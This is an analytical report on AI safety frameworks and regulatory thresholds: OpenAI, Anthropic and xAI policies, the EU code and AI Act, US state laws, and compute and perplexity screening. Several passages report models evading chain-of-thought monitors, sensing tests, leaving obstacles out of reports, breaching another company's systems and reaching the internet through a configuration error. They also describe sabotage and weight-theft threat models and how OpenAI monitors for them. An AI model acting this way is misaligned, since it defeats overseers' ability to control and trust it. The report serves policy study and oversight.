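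No test measures that directly. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the five tests that OpenAI used instead, in two stages:

- In the initial stage, the model has to find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, using their code and logs. It also has to write a small program that runs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version does.
- In the secondary stage, it has to cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and build a model that does well in a machine-learning competition.

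OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, did not. The two models scored very close together on a broader index of capability, so the classification depended heavily on tests of research work. thezvi considers the five tests too few to give a full picture, but good enough when OpenAI's staff combine them with their experience of using the model. That seems fair, since none of the tests measures how much faster a whole team works. But relying on staff experience leaves outsiders unable to repeat the most important part of the judgement.

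The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list separate tests for High and Critical biological capabilities, but only tests for High capability in self-improvement. Readers therefore learn that the model has crossed the High threshold for self-improvement, but no dedicated test shows how far it is from the Critical threshold.

OpenAI then worked out how a model at this level could cause harm. A model that helps with research might alter test results, plant weaknesses in research software or mislead researchers about experiments. If these contributions passed review, they could compromise the safety of later models. A model might also obtain passwords or copies of model weights and run without permission. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring for misaligned behaviour and stronger containment during internal training and testing.

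Monitoring may work less well on the model that made it necessary. According to the same system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. thezvi accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage when they have access to both reasoning and actions, but doubts that the safeguards would be enough "if it mattered most".

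### What the EU's code of practice requires of a framework

Companies that sign the European Commission's code of practice must write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. The code covers systemic risks, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Every signatory must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

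For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers. It must base them on what models can do, though it may add other measures, such as estimates of risk or a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. At least one tier must lie above anything the company's model has reached. This prevents the company from running out of useful thresholds, since an ability that every current model already has can no longer serve as a warning sign.

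The company must then write and justify acceptance criteria, which explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Its framework must also outline the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model. It may proceed only when the risk is acceptable again.

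At this point the company applies a safety margin, which must allow for weak tests, safeguards that users get round, and the possibility that a model becomes more capable after its assessment. In the invented case, the allowed increase is 0.1 percentage points a year and the safeguarded model adds an estimated 0.08. The model would pass with a margin of a tenth, which lowers the limit to 0.09, but fail with a margin of a half, which lowers it to 0.05. The code requires a margin appropriate to the risk but sets no figure, so companies have a lot of freedom over a choice that can decide whether a model passes.

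The code therefore regulates how a company sets its thresholds but lets the company choose the levels. This makes some sense while capability tests change every few months, since a threshold fixed by law would quickly be out of date. It also means two signatories can accept quite different amounts of risk. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025.

Some companies now have one document for legal compliance and another for their own policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal thresholds for training compute. Anthropic published a compliance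 framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025. Having separate documents lets a company go beyond the law in its own policy, but readers have to check which document contains a promise to know whether a regulator could enforce it.

California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines should make developers take their commitments more seriously, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to word them vaguely, because it is hard to prove that a developer broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

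### Outside grades, and where the frameworks are vague

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling" in the table is what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

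| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The area that includes thresholds has the lowest ceiling, so companies have less to learn from one another there than about governance. No company combined the severity of a harm with the probability it would tolerate. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without quantifying them. A company could call an uplift of either 1.2 or 5 meaningful, but in the invented case, with attackers using the model in half of their attempts, the first adds 0.1 points of risk and the second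 adds 2 points.

The assessors also found no measurable targets for safeguards against misuse. They suggest, for example, that attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help should succeed less than 1% of the time. The lack of targets is harder to justify for safeguards than for capability thresholds. Trials with people are too small to measure an uplift of 1.2 precisely, so a company that refuses to name such a threshold may only be honest about what it can measure. Safeguards are easier to measure because a company can attack its own filters thousands of times and count the successes. It would still have to allow for new tricks, but it could publish the target and the result.

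Frameworks were also vague about when companies would test their models. Seven of the companies scored 10% or less for specifying how often they would do so. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Anthropic specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power. Without such a rule, a company can keep a strict threshold but not check whether a model has crossed it.

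Commitments to halt development when safeguards fall short were weaker still, and only four companies scored at least 50% for them. One of the four, xAI, said that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The words "may", "material" and "unjustifiable" all leave xAI room to decide whether to act.

Some dangers have no threshold. Cohere left out the risk that models act autonomously or copy themselves because it judged that studies of this risk lacked mature methods. That is a reasonable criticism of the studies, but a company that waits for mature evidence before setting any threshold will have none while the evidence is most uncertain.

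The percentages deserve some caution because SaferAI chose the criteria and weights, and had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The results differed mainly because SaferAI graded only written commitments. A company could earn a good mark for a clear threshold even if it was set far too high. A company also may not keep its commitments. For example, xAI had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The scores for single criteria, especially those near zero for every company, are more informative than the ranking.

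### Thresholds that moved as models approached them

A company that sets a threshold years in advance may later have good reasons to change it, but its commercial incentive to do so is strongest just before one of its models crosses it. SaferAI found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. It also noted that when companies do not explain each change, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something new or is backsliding.

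xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version of August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Had the draft become policy, xAI would have had a model above its own thresholds within weeks. This looks bad, but the timing does not prove that Grok 4's results led xAI to remove the thresholds.

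OpenAI reduced its four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) to two in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger. The change was smaller than that report suggests, because the 2023 rule applied to a model's risk score after safeguards, while the new levels describe its capabilities before safeguards. A model rated High in 2025 might therefore have counted as medium under the 2023 rule once its safeguards were in place.

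OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle political manipulation through its terms of service and monitoring. This reduced scrutiny before release, since terms of service apply only once people are using the model.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch praised the revised framework for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together and for its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the post also called the framework "underspecified" because its sections on safeguards did not say how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, which on this view made it a weak commitment.

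### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Once a model had certain abilities, Anthropic had to meet the standard for the next level. It promised to pause training more capable models if it could not. It dropped that pledge in its February 2026 rewrite, which introduced the plans, recommendations and risk reports described earlier.

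Anthropic worried about pausing while careless rivals continued. It also argued that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards without help from governments. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to stop unless it met the security standard for its fourth level, but as SaferAI noted, the May 2025 version had not yet defined that standard or how well safeguards against misuse would have to work at that level.

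Critics saw the withdrawal as a broken promise, and the timing partly supports them. A pledge to pause constrains a company very little while its models are far from the threshold, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as its models became capable enough for it to matter. The company's reasons for withdrawing would also have been good reasons in 2023, when it made the pledge, because it already had competitors and testing was less developed than it is now.

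Still, if Anthropic no longer intended to keep its old pledge, the pledge would have been a poor guide to what the company would do. The new policy describes the company's intentions more accurately, and the risk reports give outsiders more to examine. But the new policy drops a condition that would have stopped the company even when its managers thought it wiser to continue. SaferAI graded the old policy, so Anthropic's first-place ranking does not apply to the new one.

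### OpenAI outgrows its framework

OpenAI began its 2026 revision under different pressure. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in another model, Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

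These events exposed two gaps in the framework. Its High level mainly controlled release, but the Hugging Face breach happened before any release. The 2025 version also described security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. The company had promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had suitable safeguards, so it had to define many of them when a model was already at or near that level.

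OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run and required stronger isolation for any program that a model writes and runs. Much of the work on Astra stayed on hold until it met the new standard, and OpenAI moved safety research to the secure systems first.

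OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The new rule covers all such work for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. This capability threshold is practical because staff can compare a new model with a familiar one without estimating anyone's chance of building a weapon. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, three teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is a good reason not to apply the rule to every small model.

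Within weeks of the new measures taking effect, monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October in response. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported this from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. By then, models and their safeguards had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. The system now also pauses work automatically if a research model reaches the internet.

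OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these arguments will eventually become safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that aviation and nuclear companies use, but admits that matching their rigour will be hard. The company was working on a framework to codify the practice, but in mid-November it still rated GPT-6.2 as High or Critical under the Preparedness Framework, so its practice had changed faster than its written policy.

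OpenAI says it revised the policy because testing and training now carry risks that used to arise mainly after release. The Free Press Journal added that much of the framework dated from 2023. Unlike xAI and Anthropic, OpenAI tightened its practice as a model reached the threshold. But it did so only after one of its models had broken into another company, and it decided for itself when each pause should end.

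OpenAI has since proposed thresholds for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported in December 2026 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, wanted developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones. Anthropic gave the same problem as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone. The proposal would solve this problem only if every leading developer accepted the same thresholds and someone outside the companies could check the evidence.

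## Screening models by compute, company size and perplexity

The capability thresholds in company frameworks depend on thorough tests, which take specialists weeks and can only be run once a model exists. No regulator could demand these tests for every model that a university or a start-up trains. Regulators therefore need a screening threshold to pick out the models worth testing, preferably one they can apply before training starts.

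Training compute is the usual measure for screening models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a compute threshold exempts almost everyone else. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, suggests further criteria for a screening threshold. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state department must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple, and developers can generally tell in advance whether they will cross it, but outsiders can verify the result less easily.

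### Estimating training compute

For a language model, a common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The six is roughly the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and correcting the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

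Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider who doesn't know these numbers can estimate compute from the hardware instead. If 20,000 chips have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each and run at 40% of it, they need 52 days to reach the same total. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 145 days and cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

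The formula covers only the main training run. Developers then add fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they have to keep a running total.

Some proposals set a threshold for computers as well as models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions a figure of 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips. Such a cluster, running at full speed, would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours.

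### Scope tests in the EU and three American states

The EU's AI Act and three US state laws use compute to decide which developers of general-purpose models have extra duties. The state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Other rules classify AI systems by use, regardless of size.

| Law | Test | Dates | Main duties |
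|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Since August 2025 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53, frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Since 1 January 2026 | Also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report on risks from internal use |
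| New York RAISE Act | California's two tests | From 1 January 2027 | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours; large developers also file details of their ownership and share the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | California's two tests | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Similar, with 72 hours for incidents; large developers also pay for a yearly independent audit |

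In California, a developer that meets the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold has light duties. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the state requires a transparency report from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But a smaller developer's report can be limited to matters such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers must publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds, so a simple revenue test determines which frontier developers must set these more complex thresholds.

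New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment substituted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In the amended text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the clause that sets these fines mentions only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents but seems to face no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

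Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's mandatory audits the most significant difference from the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on internal controls and the company's compliance with the law. The company still chooses its own capability thresholds, and the auditor's task does not include deciding whether they are strict enough.

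All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. They exclude the risk from information that people can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Because the baseline is the information available without foundation models, a developer can defend an answer by pointing to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot. This avoids the moving baseline that worried Alaga and Chen.

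The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, which would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for the model in the example. This spares the many businesses that adapt a model for their own use from a provider's obligations. However, a person can strip the safeguards from an open-weights model with a tiny fraction of that compute, so the rule does not cover one of the modifications most likely to increase misuse.

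The state laws set no such fraction. They count a developer's fine-tuning compute together with that of the original training run, but they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that only fine-tunes a rival's model would therefore probably fall outside the definition.

### Two kinds of drift

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations. That year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. By then, a threshold first used to identify frontier models would also cover many that are well behind the frontier.

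Meanwhile, better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites research by Ho and colleagues that put this gain at roughly threefold a year for language models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, or grown about fourfold a year. The table starts both trends at 10²⁶ operations for simplicity.

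| Years later | Compute needed for the same abilities | Compute of the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

After two years, a model with the abilities that once required 10²⁶ operations falls below the state laws' threshold and barely exceeds the EU's. A regulator would have to lower the threshold ninefold to keep covering those abilities, but raise it sixteenfold to keep covering only the leading developers. The two resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of 144, so updating the threshold requires first deciding what it is for.

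California has mostly chosen to regulate models at the frontier. The yearly review must recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which implies a threshold that rises as models improve. Yet the same law contains a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. A rising threshold makes sense if society builds defences against each new ability in the meantime, but it suits an ability such as designing a pathogen poorly, because that may stay dangerous however many companies' models have already had it.

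The department can only recommend changes, whereas *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly, using capability tests to check whether they are still set correctly. That seems necessary with drift this fast, because if a legislature takes two years to change a threshold, the new one may be wrong by a factor of nine when it takes effect.

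### What compute leaves out

Even among models from the same year, training compute can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI seems to have put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. The misranking matters little if both models are far above the threshold, since a screen only has to select models for closer review. But a threshold between the two would have selected only GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

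*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists other defects. Models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, and training compute does not reflect how widely people use a model. Developers are also moving compute from training to inference (running the finished model). A model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer, but its training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing compute thresholds it reviewed covered inference. Both works still describe compute as useful for initial filtering.

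Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* lists four methods from Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending unusually large amounts of compute on inference. Companies might use any of these just to save money, so a regulator could not treat them as signs of bad faith.

Secret training is also a problem for compute thresholds. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a compute threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters that someone monitors and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Techniques for spreading a training run over many small clusters would undermine the first condition, and efficiency gains undermine the second. Regulators could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but that would make the system more intrusive and more expensive.

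Regulators also have no independent technical way to check compute totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that they rely on figures that developers report themselves. Chip purchases and electricity use would reveal that a developer had understated its compute tenfold, but they are unlikely to show whether a training run used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

### Judging the company instead of the model

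A company's revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous its models are, but it indicates whether the company can afford to comply. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Publishing a framework, reporting every three months and preparing for an audit require lawyers and security staff, which are harder for a small company to afford. The test includes affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid the requirements by placing its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

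Regulation could go further and apply mainly to companies rather than models. Security, monitoring and the handling of unreleased models are company-wide practices, so rules about them do not depend on when an update counts as a new model. A check at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach. SB 53 already takes this approach in part by requiring large developers to report on risks from using their models internally.

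*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* nevertheless considers generic developer-level thresholds undesirable for now. The difficulty is that a small company can build a dangerous model. The 10²⁶ training run in the earlier example costs about $140 million, which a start-up with no revenue could raise from investors. The start-up would count as a frontier developer but would not have to write a framework or publish any assessment of catastrophic risk. If efficiency tripled each year, a model with the same abilities would cost about $15 million after two years at the same chip prices, and its developer would have no duties under the three state laws.

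The revenue test is also slow, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company whose revenue passed $500 million in February 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028, and in Illinois the audit requirement would begin 90 days after that. The company could release several models in that time.

Revenue is a better basis for deciding how much paperwork a company must complete than for deciding whether anyone checks its model for dangerous abilities. For instance, a small developer above the compute threshold could give its model to a government institute for a short set of tests and be exempt from the framework. None of the three state laws provides for this.

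### Measuring how well a model predicts

In an essay OpenAI published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by a different measure, perplexity (how well a model predicts text), and agree on limits based partly on it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) dates the proposal to 22 November and reports that Sam Altman endorsed it.

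A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To measure its log-perplexity, testers give it text that was not in its training data and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually followed:

log-perplexity = average of −ln *p* over all tokens

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each correct token. If a model gives four correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the values of −ln *p* are 0.11, 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61. Their average is 0.90, so the perplexity is about 2.5. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have an average of zero and a perplexity of 1.

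OpenAI measures this on a snapshot of its own code, using base models, which have been through the main training run but not the later stages. The third column of the table converts each score, assuming natural logarithms, into the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model with that score gives to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Abilities that Pachocki connects with it |
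|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model used on open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Expected next stage | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Perplexity solves the problem of efficiency drift. If a developer trains an equally good predictor with a third of the compute, the compute figure falls but the perplexity score stays the same. For this reason, a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR, quoted by thezvi, preferred it to compute alone. The score is available later than a compute forecast, but developers can measure it easily during training and estimate the final value from smaller runs.

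Pachocki expects AI itself to speed up the improvement. He thinks models could produce a rush of advances in pretraining, the main training run, as early as 2027, and that progress in monitoring is unlikely to keep up. He therefore proposes that developers commit not to exceed a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI has since adopted much of this as a company position. It wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations and to make monitorability the main condition for passing the first threshold.

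Perplexity would have to meet a higher standard under Pachocki's plan than as a screening threshold, because reaching a limit would halt development, perhaps until someone invents a new kind of monitor. The proposal also does not say what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times. PYMNTS adds that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

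### Whether perplexity can carry a shared limit

Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Two models might predict a passage equally well, with values of −ln *p* that add up to 200 for each. If the first model splits the passage into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the second splits it into 200 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.00. This difference comes only from how the text is divided, but it is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's recent models.

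Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes this difference. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested this when he published a score for his company's MAI-2 base model. That score, 0.819, could be compared directly with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. He called this access a special case.

Differences in training data are harder to remove. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whatever else it can do. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* mentions this as an obstacle to a shared cap. A binding limit would make the problem worse by giving developers a reason to want a bad score. A developer could leave some code out of its training data and score worse on OpenAI's test, with a model that is still just as capable in biology. An independent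 body could reduce the problem by testing models on a varied, secret set of texts, but it would need access to every company's base models.

OpenAI's Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. On OpenAI's graph, as thezvi reads it, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they are almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI's models learned to work through long problems step by step, and most of their progress came from training done after pretraining. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

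The most basic objection to a perplexity threshold is that it is unclear what a score means for a model's abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the graph. Pachocki concedes this and treats it as a reason for caution, since the next abilities may be ones that nobody is testing for. That is a fair argument for looking closely at any model that predicts much better than its predecessors, but it does not help anyone choose a threshold. With a capability threshold, an analyst can at least try to estimate how much an ability would raise the risk of an attack, but there is no way to make that estimate from a log-perplexity of 0.70.

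The historical pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many things improved together at OpenAI, so a lower score may have accompanied the mathematical results without causing them, as thezvi notes. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, worries that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Some text is also inherently unpredictable, so there is a floor below which no model's score can fall, and nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, a small drop in the score could accompany a large jump in ability, so equal drops would not correspond to equal increases in danger.

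Most of these problems matter less if each developer compares a model only with its own earlier ones, on the same text and with the same tokens. A regulator could require full capability tests whenever a base model's log-perplexity falls 0.03 below that of the last model fully tested. This rule would have required five rounds of tests between GPT-4 and the model that scored 0.76. It would have required few or none between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the regulator would also need a trigger that doesn't depend on perplexity, such as a fixed number of months.

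## Risk tiers in law for particular uses of AI

A language model has the same training compute and perplexity whether an employer uses it to write job adverts or to reject applicants, but only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. Several laws therefore sort AI systems by use, and attach more duties to the uses that can do more harm.

### The EU's four tiers

The tiers in the EU's AI Act depend on use, apart from a compute test for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels: banned practices, high-risk systems, limited-risk systems, and all other systems. The table splits the high-risk level in two and gives the dates as amended in July 2026 by a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

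| Tier | Examples | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; recognising emotions at work or school; "nudification" apps | Nobody may sell or use the system | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for intimate images and child abuse material |
| High-risk, listed uses | Recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking | Manage risks, check data, keep records, allow human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
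| High-risk, regulated products | Medical devices, toys, lifts | Largely the same, checked during the product's usual approval | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people they are dealing with AI; mark synthetic content | 2 August 2026; for marking by older systems, 2 December 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Most other AI | None specific to the tier | Not applicable |

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Organisations that use the system must assign competent people to oversee it, and some, mainly public bodies, lenders and insurers, must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. For most listed uses, including recruitment, providers check their own compliance, so heightened oversight rarely includes an outside examination before the system goes on sale.

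The rules for listed uses were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards on how to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and published their first harmonised standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the rules will take effect even if the remaining standards are not ready.

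Systems already on the market also get lenient treatment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the rules for listed uses will cover a system sold before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Which uses count as high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and the product needs approval from an independent body. The Omnibus narrowed this category. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software used only for convenience or better performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. For example, software that shortens waiting times for a lift would not normally be a safety component, but software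 that detects a person between closing doors would be.

The other route is a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance or recognising their emotions where the law allows it
- critical infrastructure, including road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity
- education, including admissions, marking and detecting cheating
- employment, from targeted job adverts to dismissal
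- essential services, such as public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
- law enforcement, including judging the reliability of evidence
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

The list names particular uses within each of these areas, so a system is not high-risk merely because it belongs to one of them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. The gate is not high-risk if it only confirms the traveller's identity, but it becomes high-risk if it also compares the face with a criminal database. Software that scores creditworthiness is high-risk if it scores private individuals, but not if it scores only companies.

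### An exemption that does not measure risk

A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 6*. This sounds like an invitation to estimate risk. In practice, the provider checks whether the system is meant to do any of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already finished
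- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that comes later

According to the draft guidelines, meeting one of these conditions is enough for the exemption, with no separate test of whether the system poses a significant risk. The European Commission accepts that some risks may remain, but reasons that such systems do not usually have a material influence on the decision. The exemption therefore depends on how much a system influences a decision, not on how likely or severe the harm would be.

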